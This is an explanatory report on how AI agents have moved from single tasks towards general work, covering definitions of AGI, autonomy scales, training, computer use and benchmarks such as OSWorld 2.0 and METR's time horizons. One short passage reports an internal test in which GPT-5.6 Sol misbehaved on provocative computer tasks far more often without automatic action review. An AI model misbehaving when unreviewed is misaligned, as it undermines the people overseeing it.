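# From task-specific AI agents to artificial general intelligence: the expected path, its milestones and the future roles of agents

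## What task-specific agents, general-purpose agents and AGI are

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code and commands. The first agents were programs built for a single function. Many researchers and companies expect agents to take on a widening range of work until they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether and when that happens depends partly on the technology and partly on what people mean by these terms, on which they disagree widely.

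Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" has no standard definition. They compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script that calls a language model at one point and then files a form might meet OpenAI's definition, because it completes a task for the customer, but fail Anthropic's, because the script controls the steps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more broadly as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in the environment it operates in.

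### The loop, and two kinds of agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to sort customer messages. The agent's goal is to put every message in the right queue. It reads a new message, which is its observation, and chooses an action, such as attaching the label "refund". The result may be that the label is attached, that the system returns an error, or that the message turns out to contain a complaint about delivery as well. This result feeds into the next observation, and the loop repeats until the inbox is empty or somebody stops it. The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold, supplies the tools and memory and runs the loop.

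An agent that does only this sorting is task-specific. Its developers gave it an inbox, a handful of labels and no means of doing anything else. A general-purpose agent could sort the same inbox, work out why so many customers are returning one model of kettle, and book the owner's trip to a trade fair, without anyone rebuilding it between tasks. To investigate the kettle returns, it would go through order records, a spreadsheet and a few hundred complaints. Both agents may well run on the same language model. The difference can lie entirely in their tools and permissions, so an agent's narrow range of tasks doesn't prove that its model can do nothing else.

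Breadth of tasks, quality of performance and autonomy can vary independently, so a general-purpose agent isn't necessarily more advanced than a task-specific one. The sorter might outperform any clerk and run all night unsupervised, though it can only sort. The general-purpose agent might be mediocre at booking travel and ask permission before every payment. Feng and colleagues give a more extreme example, an agent that has only a calculator and works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. It is highly autonomous even though it can do very little. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools and keeps asking its user for feedback.

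### Performance against generality

The best-known scale for breadth and quality comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a grid with performance down the side and generality across the top. The paper's examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills) |
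|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through a website, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | the voice assistants Siri and Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | none yet |
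| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold (the shapes of proteins) | none yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

(Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and many accounts still use that name.)

Two rules matter most in applying this grid. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a Competent writer of English has to match the median among people fluent in English. And a general system's grade is the minimum level it reaches over most tasks. In 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level, but they were still at the Emerging level in most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues graded them Emerging AGI. A general system therefore can't move up a level by excelling in one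 field, even if it outdoes every living mathematician.

The phrase "most tasks" is imprecise. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or fix the share a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* also noted that they give no number of tasks at which a narrow system becomes a general one. A later comparison of definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), rates the grid highly for making generality explicit, but finds no agreed procedure for revising the levels. It adds that the choice of benchmarks and the certification of results remain tied to the institution that wrote the scale. That institution also builds the systems being rated, so it is fair to want someone else to assess them. The grid is very useful as a vocabulary,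 but it can't yet settle a dispute over how to classify a system.

### Two scales of autonomy

Morris and colleagues rated autonomy separately from the grid, on a scale from 0 to 5 based on the AI's role. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1, the AI is a tool, such as an app that translates a street sign. At level 2, it is a consultant with a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it, for example to summarise a stack of documents. At level 3, it is a collaborator on equal terms. At level 4, "expert", the AI leads the work and a person gives guidance or does some parts. At level 5, "AI as an agent", it is fully autonomous. Their example of level 5 was a personal assistant that nobody had yet built.

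In "Levels of AGI", greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy. AI as a consultant becomes likely with Emerging AGI, and AI as a fully autonomous agent only with Exceptional AGI or better. People may still choose less autonomy than a system's capability allows, for safety, for teaching, or because they enjoy doing the task themselves.

Feng and colleagues instead define each level by what the user still has to do. They keep the model, the tools and the request the same and change only the user's role. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared.

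| Level | The user is | How the work on the request goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports when asked and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | a collaborator | They share a plan. The agent reads reports while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and the user can take over any step. |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks which literature to pursue and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment or pause it, but not take the wheel. |
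| 4 | an approver | The agent shows its plan without inviting comment. It turns to the user for logins and for sign-off on the format of the report. |
| 5 | an observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

The two scales use "consultant" in opposite senses. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that waits for a person to call on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the AI calls on. The scales differ more seriously at the top level. Morris and colleagues' level 5 requires the system to know when to consult people, but Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent cannot consult anyone because it takes no input after the request.

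Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, because a developer can make a strong agent ask before every step or let a weak one run unattended on simple, well-defined work. That seems correct, and it means that an agent's independence isn't enough to show that it is intelligent. But their proposed measure of autonomy also depends on capability. A tester picks a success threshold and runs the agent alone. If the agent reaches the threshold, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and continues down the levels until it succeeds. The result shows the least help the agent needs, and better agents generally need less. How much autonomy an agent can use well is therefore a separate quantity from how much its developers allow it.

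Scales like these have a long history. Sheridan and Verplank made a ten-level one for remote-controlled undersea work, and carmakers use another for self-driving. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed for AI agents and sets stricter controls for the higher ones.

### OpenAI's five stages

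These scales are not forecasts, though OpenAI's five-level scale comes closer to being one. The company showed it to staff in July 2024, and Bloomberg reproduced the document. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organisations, which do the work of a whole organisation. According to PYMNTS, a reasoner should solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and an agent should be able to spend several days acting for its user. OpenAI placed itself at the first level at the time and thought it was approaching the second.

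The order puts thinking before acting, acting before inventing, and single agents before groups. Much of that is sensible, because an agent that reasons badly will go wrong within a few steps, and nobody can staff an organisation with agents that don't work. The case for putting agents before innovators is weaker. AlphaFold advanced protein research without conversing with anyone or acting on a user's behalf for days, and Morris and colleagues, who cite protein folding as a case of AI advancing discovery, thought an exceptional narrow system might be enough for that kind of work. Invention in one field therefore doesn't have to wait for agents, and the order is better read as a route for a single general system that reaches each level in turn.

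OpenAI's scale also has no level marked AGI, as Goldman (2024) noted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. By OpenAI's own definition, AGI probably falls somewhere below the top level, since a system could outperform people at most jobs and still be unable to run a firm.

### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article about military technology. From 2001, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ben Goertzel spread it among computer scientists. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that some researchers thought the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and wanted a name for its original ambition. According to Mitchell, common definitions later dropped physical tasks because robots still struggled to fold laundry and turn doorknobs, and came to cover only what a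 person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, holds that neither machines nor people can have it, because different abilities trade off against one another.

Among those who do use the term, four definitions cover most of the range.

In OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, which Morris and colleagues match to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile. It also requires autonomy, so a system that could do all the work might not qualify if its owners tightly limited what it could do on its own. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities have no clear price, and that a test of economic value seems to require deployment, which law or custom could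 block however able the system was. OpenAI now puts less emphasis on the idea. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) described the company's new principles as increasingly about the present.

Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" comes later and also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Minimal AGI sets a relatively low bar for quality, since Morris and colleagues put Legg's earlier, similar definition at Competent, the 50th percentile, but it requires consistency across tasks. According to The Decoder, Legg proposes a test in which the system must pass all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access must search for weak points for months and find none. A system that outdid most professionals at their jobs but kept failing at something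 any adult can do might satisfy the charter and fail Legg's test.

The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind set up in September 2026 with Legg as one of three directors, defines AGI more strictly still, as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Other researchers want to score AI against a profile of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, uses the abilities of a well-educated adult. At the least demanding end of the range, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality is what matters, and that the leading language models of the day were therefore already AGI.

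These definitions are far apart. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, clearly counts as AGI under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, as ChatGPT did three years earlier, but not under the DeepMind Institute's. The institute's launch essay, published two weeks after Astra's release and summarised in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), said that current systems still fail at some basic tasks.

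People disagree about whether the charter's definition has been met. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Legg doubts that Astra meets even OpenAI's own standard, according to a Financial Times interview reported by 凤凰网 (2026, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*). Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that no contract depended on the word any longer, which led Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, to conclude that "AGI" had become a marketing term.

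That may be too cynical, but the charter's sentence does leave open which people a system has to outperform and how to count "most" of the work. At the launch, OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game, and said it could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. These jobs are impressively different, but nobody has worked out what share of the world's paid work they represent.

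## How agents built for one task became agents for many

In 2015, a developer who wanted software to sort a shop's customer messages usually trained a program on thousands of messages that staff had already labelled. The program could do nothing else, so if the shop then wanted software to check refund claims, the developer started again with new data. Developers now start from a model that can already recognise a refund claim, and they add the means to act. This change required pretraining, which gives a model broad knowledge, a scaffold, which gives it tools and memory, and reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, which trains it to use them. Early attempts at general agents each lacked at least one of these three.

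### Gato and the first language-model agents

DeepMind's Gato, which Scott Reed and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was a single neural network that played Atari games, captioned photographs, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It could do all this because its makers converted words, image patches, button presses and robot joint movements into one kind of data, a sequence of items, and trained the network to predict the next item. When that item was an action, the software around the network carried it out. Gato was trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them.

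Gato held hundreds of unrelated skills in one network, but this was fairly weak evidence of generality. It learned largely by imitating recordings of specialist programs that researchers had already trained, so someone had to solve a control task before Gato could learn it. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong. When the team trained it briefly on four new tasks, its earlier training helped with some of them but not with an Atari boxing game, and adding another task to its original 604 still required research.

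Language models took the opposite approach, learning about many subjects before being given a particular task. In pretraining, a model works through a vast amount of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This objective isn't specific to any subject, but a model predicts the next line of a refund policy better if it has learned how refunds work. By 2023, this training had given OpenAI's GPT-4 a passable knowledge of most office jobs, without anyone having to choose which ones. GPT-4 couldn't do those jobs because it only produced text.

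The first language-model agents added software, called a scaffold, around an existing model without training it further. ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and commands such as a web search. Software ran each command and pasted the result back into the model's input. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which put GPT-4 in a similar loop with web access, files and a goal. It attracted wide attention, but users soon found that it repeated itself and strayed from the goal. That July, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people.

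Even a small chance of error at each step can make an agent likely to fail a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, finishes a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To finish half of all 300-step tasks, it would need 99.8% accuracy at each step. GPT-4 had plenty of information about websites but almost no training in detecting that a click had failed and trying something else.

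### Training a model to act

Models practise tasks through reinforcement learning. Developers build an environment, such as a copy of an online shop, write a task for it, and add a check on the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. Suppose it tries to file a refund eight times and succeeds three times. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.375. In one common method, training then pushes up the probability of every action in a successful attempt, with a weight of 0.625 (the attempt's score minus the average), and pushes down the probability of every action in a failed attempt, with a weight of 0.375.

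The method doesn't identify which actions mattered, so it rewards some useless clicks along with the good ones. Over many thousands of tasks, the effects of these mistaken rewards largely cancel out. Habits that help, such as rereading an error message or checking a total before submitting, appear more often in successful attempts and so become more common. Unlike Gato's makers, who needed recordings of experts doing the tasks, developers using this method only need a reliable way to tell whether the result is right.

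General agents need a great many training tasks, and good ones are hard to find. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes turning the workflows of Ironclad, a contract software company, into exercises for training and testing OpenAI's agents. OpenAI wants its models to learn a business's rules, carry out procedures with many steps and check the result against the original request. A similar project in 2015 would have produced a program just for contracts, but these exercises help train a general model that must also do many other kinds of work.

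Even with training, an agent's performance still depends on its scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on small interactive games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules by playing. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the company's scaffold changed two settings to match real use more closely and that neither change was specific to this test. The same model's scores still differed by 37 points, so any claim about what a model can do also depends on the scaffold it was run with.

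### Working through the screen

Early language-model agents mostly used other software through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send commands to another. A developer has to connect each API to the agent and keep the connection working. Much of the software people use at work, such as an old accounts package or a council's planning portal, has no usable API. An agent that relies on APIs can therefore use only the software that developers have connected to it, however capable its model is.

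Computer use lets an agent operate most applications through the screen. The scaffold sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking a given point or typing some text. The scaffold performs the action and sends a new picture. People do nearly all office work through a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, so an agent that can use them can reach nearly all of that work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, singled out this change when Astra appeared, because developers no longer had to build a dedicated connection for every application. An agent can also do the awkward work between applications, like copying a figure from a scanned receipt into a web form.

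Computer-use agents took a while to work well. An agent may correctly decide to press "Submit" and still click a few pixels to the left of the button. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes this kind of failure in an early smartphone agent. On OSWorld, a 2024 test of 369 short desktop tasks, the best agent initially scored 12%, compared with 72% for people. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, trained partly by reinforcement learning, reached 38% in January 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the test. Agents have also kept getting better at finding where to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right element in a crowded professional program, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

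Agents that can use a screen often work through code instead. In a study of long desktop tasks, GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, APIs and direct changes to files, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between those methods and the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that offers both, with clicks and typing for the desktop and a command line for inspecting files and running scripts. This combination seems sensible, because a script is better for repetitive work such as renaming 400 files, but some programs can only be used through the screen.

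### One expense claim, from start to finish

The study of how models divided their effort accompanied a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026). Its 108 desktop tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the first OSWorld. They use ordinary desktop programs and 31 purpose-built websites, including stand-ins for email, banking and team chat. Two people completed every task to make sure it was possible. About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and experiment. The tasks therefore imitate professional work realistically but may leave out things a practitioner would think of.

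In one example, the user asks the agent to submit a reimbursement claim in a system named ExpenseFlow, and explains very little. The agent finds the company's guidelines already open on the screen and reads them for the account codes and the documents it must upload. The claim form, an old-fashioned web portal, requires employee details the user never mentioned, so the agent copies them from a previous claim. Then it searches the user's email for receipts and e-tickets and matches them against charges in the bank account.

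While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. An agent that never checks the inbox again will submit the wrong claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve from anything on the computer, so it has to ask the user. A second language model plays the user and answers from a limited set of facts. The agent should review the form and submit it only after getting the answer.

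Every screenshot and result takes up room in the model's context window, which limits how much material it can process at once. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task, so the window can fill long before a task is finished. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Each summary loses some detail, and after several of them the agent may no longer have a record of why it rejected a particular receipt.

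OpenAI introduced an alternative with Astra in Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work. Astra can keep notes that carry over from one window to the next, and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. On the expense claim, its notes might record that the employee number came from the March report, that the taxi was on an earlier claim, and that the user hadn't yet answered a question about the hotel. They wouldn't have to include the exact hotel bill, because Astra could look it up. Astra can also continue with parts of a job that don't depend on an unanswered question, while holding back on consequential decisions. For example, it could fill in the train fare but would have to wait to submit the form.

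### What the scores mean

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. The strict score counts only tasks in which the agent met every requirement, while the partial score gives credit for the requirements it met. Each task has about 27 requirements. If they all carried equal weight, an agent that met 25 out of 27 would get 93% partial credit and a strict score of zero.

In XLANG Lab's first tests, with the June 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% partial credit at about $72 per task. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that came in midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Basic clicking and coding rarely caused the failures. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from its own mistakes. Success also fell steeply as tasks got longer, and none of the models in that comparison completed any task that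 took people more than 163 minutes.

In September, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for Astra, which took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra's score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished 73 of every 100. It also comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and the times are simulated. Astra is probably faster than a skilled person at these tasks, but it may leave unfinished a task that the person would complete in an hour and a half.

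Later results come from several companies under different conditions. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev collected these by late November 2026:

| Agent | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab's own run |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 66.9% | 32.0% | August release, Meta's scaffold |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 68.3% | 31.4% | run by Snorkel AI, which helped to make the test |
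| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 72.6% | – | August release, offline subset |
| Sai (Simular) | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular's scaffold, $15.70 per task |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, with modified tasks and grading |

Fable 5.1 has the highest figure in both columns, but Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading, so the comparison isn't fair. Excluding it, the best strict score rose from about 21% to 32% in a few months. Changes to the tasks and grading between the June and August releases may explain some of that rise, but probably not all of it, because the improvement is so large and widespread. The gap between the columns matters more to anyone thinking of having an agent file their expenses, because an accounts department will send back a claim that contains mistakes. The best agents now do most of the work on most of these tasks, but they finish only about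 a third of them without a mistake.

### Making a general agent specific again

Most companies want an agent for particular tasks, and they can make one from a general model without any training. The shop that sells kettles, for example, wants its messages sorted. It writes instructions that list the six queues and tell the agent never to promise a refund, and the scaffold places these in front of the model at the start of every job. The shop may then add skill files. A skill file is a folder of written guidance for one kind of work, such as checking the warranty on a kettle, often with templates or small programs. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and later published it as an open standard. The agent starts with only the name and a short description of each skill, and opens the full guidance when a task needs it, so a shop can keep dozens of skills without filling the context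 window.

The idea goes back at least to Voyager, a 2023 agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. It saved the working code it wrote to a library and reused it later, so its abilities grew without any change to the model.

Permissions, the last layer, are rules in the software around the model. Instructions and skill files only influence the model, which may misread or forget them, but a sorter without access to the payment system can't issue a refund even if it tries. This protection helps because capable agents still do careless things. In XLANG Lab's tests, one agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site with a secret access key in one of its files. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio when it had only 398 megabytes of disk space left.

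Software can also review each action before an agent takes it. In an internal OpenAI test using computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved 22.0% of the time without automatic review and 4.3% with it. The model was the same in both cases, so the reduction came from how it was deployed.

"Task-specific" now often describes how a model is deployed. When Astra launched, Cognition was adding it to Devin, a programming agent, and the legal software company Harvey had tested it on legal work. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organisations working in those fields.

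Some agents and programs do only one task. A spam filter that handles billions of messages doesn't need a model that understands tax law, and running one would be very expensive. Price also affects which general model a company picks. OpenAI charges a quarter as much per token for GPT-6.2 Sol as for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Sol nearly matches Astra on one coding test (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The cheaper model is probably good enough for sorting messages.

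### How wide the range really is

General models can do work in a wide range of fields. In Agents' Last Exam, agents use real software to do more than 1,000 tasks that experts supplied from 55 professional subfields. Astra scored 59.3% on it at launch. Rojas reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more in November at less than a third of the cost, which puts it at about 64.5%. Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with work that would have been three separate research programmes ten years ago: designing three working electronic devices from scratch, solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

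However, all three are technical fields in which it is relatively easy to tell whether an answer is right. Ordinary work can be harder for agents. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

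A broader check is to compare the tasks developers test agents on with the jobs people do. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 occupations in the United States. They used O*NET, a government database that describes what each occupation involves, and had a language model match a sample of 10,288 tasks to fields of work and to skills. When they checked 90 of the matches by hand, agreement was around 90% for both fields and skills.

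The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American employment. Other fields get very little attention even though most of their work already happens on computers:

| Field of work | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which Wang and colleagues weight at 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, and mostly leave out dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job. Personal care, which is low-paid and largely physical, also gets little attention. Many of the tasks are simpler than the work they represent, and 27% of them need only one skill.

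The researchers also estimated how complex a task agents could complete alone. They counted the distinct steps in each task, calculated the success rate at each number of steps, and took the highest number at which agents still reached a chosen rate, such as 80%. Even in software, where agents get the most practice, success dropped sharply as the steps increased. In most other fields, the benchmarks had hardly any tasks with more than six steps, so the researchers couldn't find the limit there.

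Agents could still be good at management or law, because a count of test questions measures only what developers have examined. The count also depends on which benchmarks the researchers included and how many questions each contained. But there is good reason to expect the gaps to affect ability too. Wang and colleagues think developers favour fields where tasks are easy to specify and results easy to verify, and reinforcement learning needs tasks with the same properties. It is easy to check whether a refund reached the right account, but it may take months to learn whether a manager handled a quarrel between two colleagues well, and the colleagues may never agree.

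In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET. They expect AI's effects to stay very uneven, and note that many tasks already can't justify the price of a leading model. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they think the best models matter most, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and it deliberately omits government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to find out where an expensive model is worth its price, but a poor way to test whether an agent is general, because it leaves out the dull, low-value work on which a general agent might fail.

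## How progress towards general agents is measured

Most benchmarks don't last long enough to track progress over several years. Once agents can do nearly all of a test's tasks, better agents can't score much higher, and scores on the harder test that replaces it aren't directly comparable with the old ones. Two organisations have built measures meant to outlast any single test. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, which it calls a time horizon. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

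### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure on 170 tasks, mostly software work. The shortest involve a single decision, such as which of four files is a shell script, and take a person a few seconds. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes when the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. It takes eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

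To measure how long the tasks take, METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

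The people who attempted the tasks knew their field but had never seen the particular project. Excluding tasks that take only seconds, they succeeded in about half of their attempts (286 of 558), so a 50% success rate for an AI is better than it sounds.

Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues described the decline with a logistic function:

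p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The researchers chose the h and β that best fit each agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon.

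An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. It usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, and β is 0.6 when the logarithms are to base 2. This value of β is invented, but it produces a gap like the ones METR finds. Then log h − log t is the number of times 100 minutes has to be halved to reach the length of the task.

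| Length of task | Halvings from 100 minutes | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2.3 | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 1 | 65% |
| 100 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 200 minutes | −1 | 35% |
| 400 minutes | −2 | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), so 100 minutes must be halved 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 times. Since 2 to the power 2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is 100 / 5 = 20 minutes. The curve falls gradually, so a modest gain in reliability requires a much shorter task.

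Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, although both grew at almost the same rate. In the example, a 95% success rate would limit the agent to tasks of only about three minutes. A company that wants to leave an agent unattended probably cares more about the three-minute figure than the 100-minute one, but the researchers had too few tasks to measure such high reliability with confidence.

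In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggests that the curve may have this shape because an agent runs the same risk of making a mistake that makes it fail in each minute of a task, counted in human time. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a human 100 minutes would then complete 80% of those that take 32 minutes, because 0.5 to the power 0.32 is about 0.8. The 50% horizon would therefore be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. The gap METR measured is larger, probably because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and some short ones are very hard for AI.

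An agent usually either succeeds on every attempt at a given task or fails on every attempt. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on each task, and running it again after a failure helps less than the 50% figure suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task. If the attempts were independent, METR's kind of model would predict unanimous results, all successes or all failures, in about 60% of cases, but 83% were unanimous.

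### How fast the horizon has grown

In early 2025, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the leading models succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. Since then the horizon has moved a long way:

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
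| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). They trusted this rate more than their estimate of any single model's horizon. If their tasks were unusually easy for AI, they would overestimate every model's horizon, but the growth rate would change little.

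The rate of progress seems to have increased. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR released a revised set of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). On these tasks, the doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days, the same as on the old tasks, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

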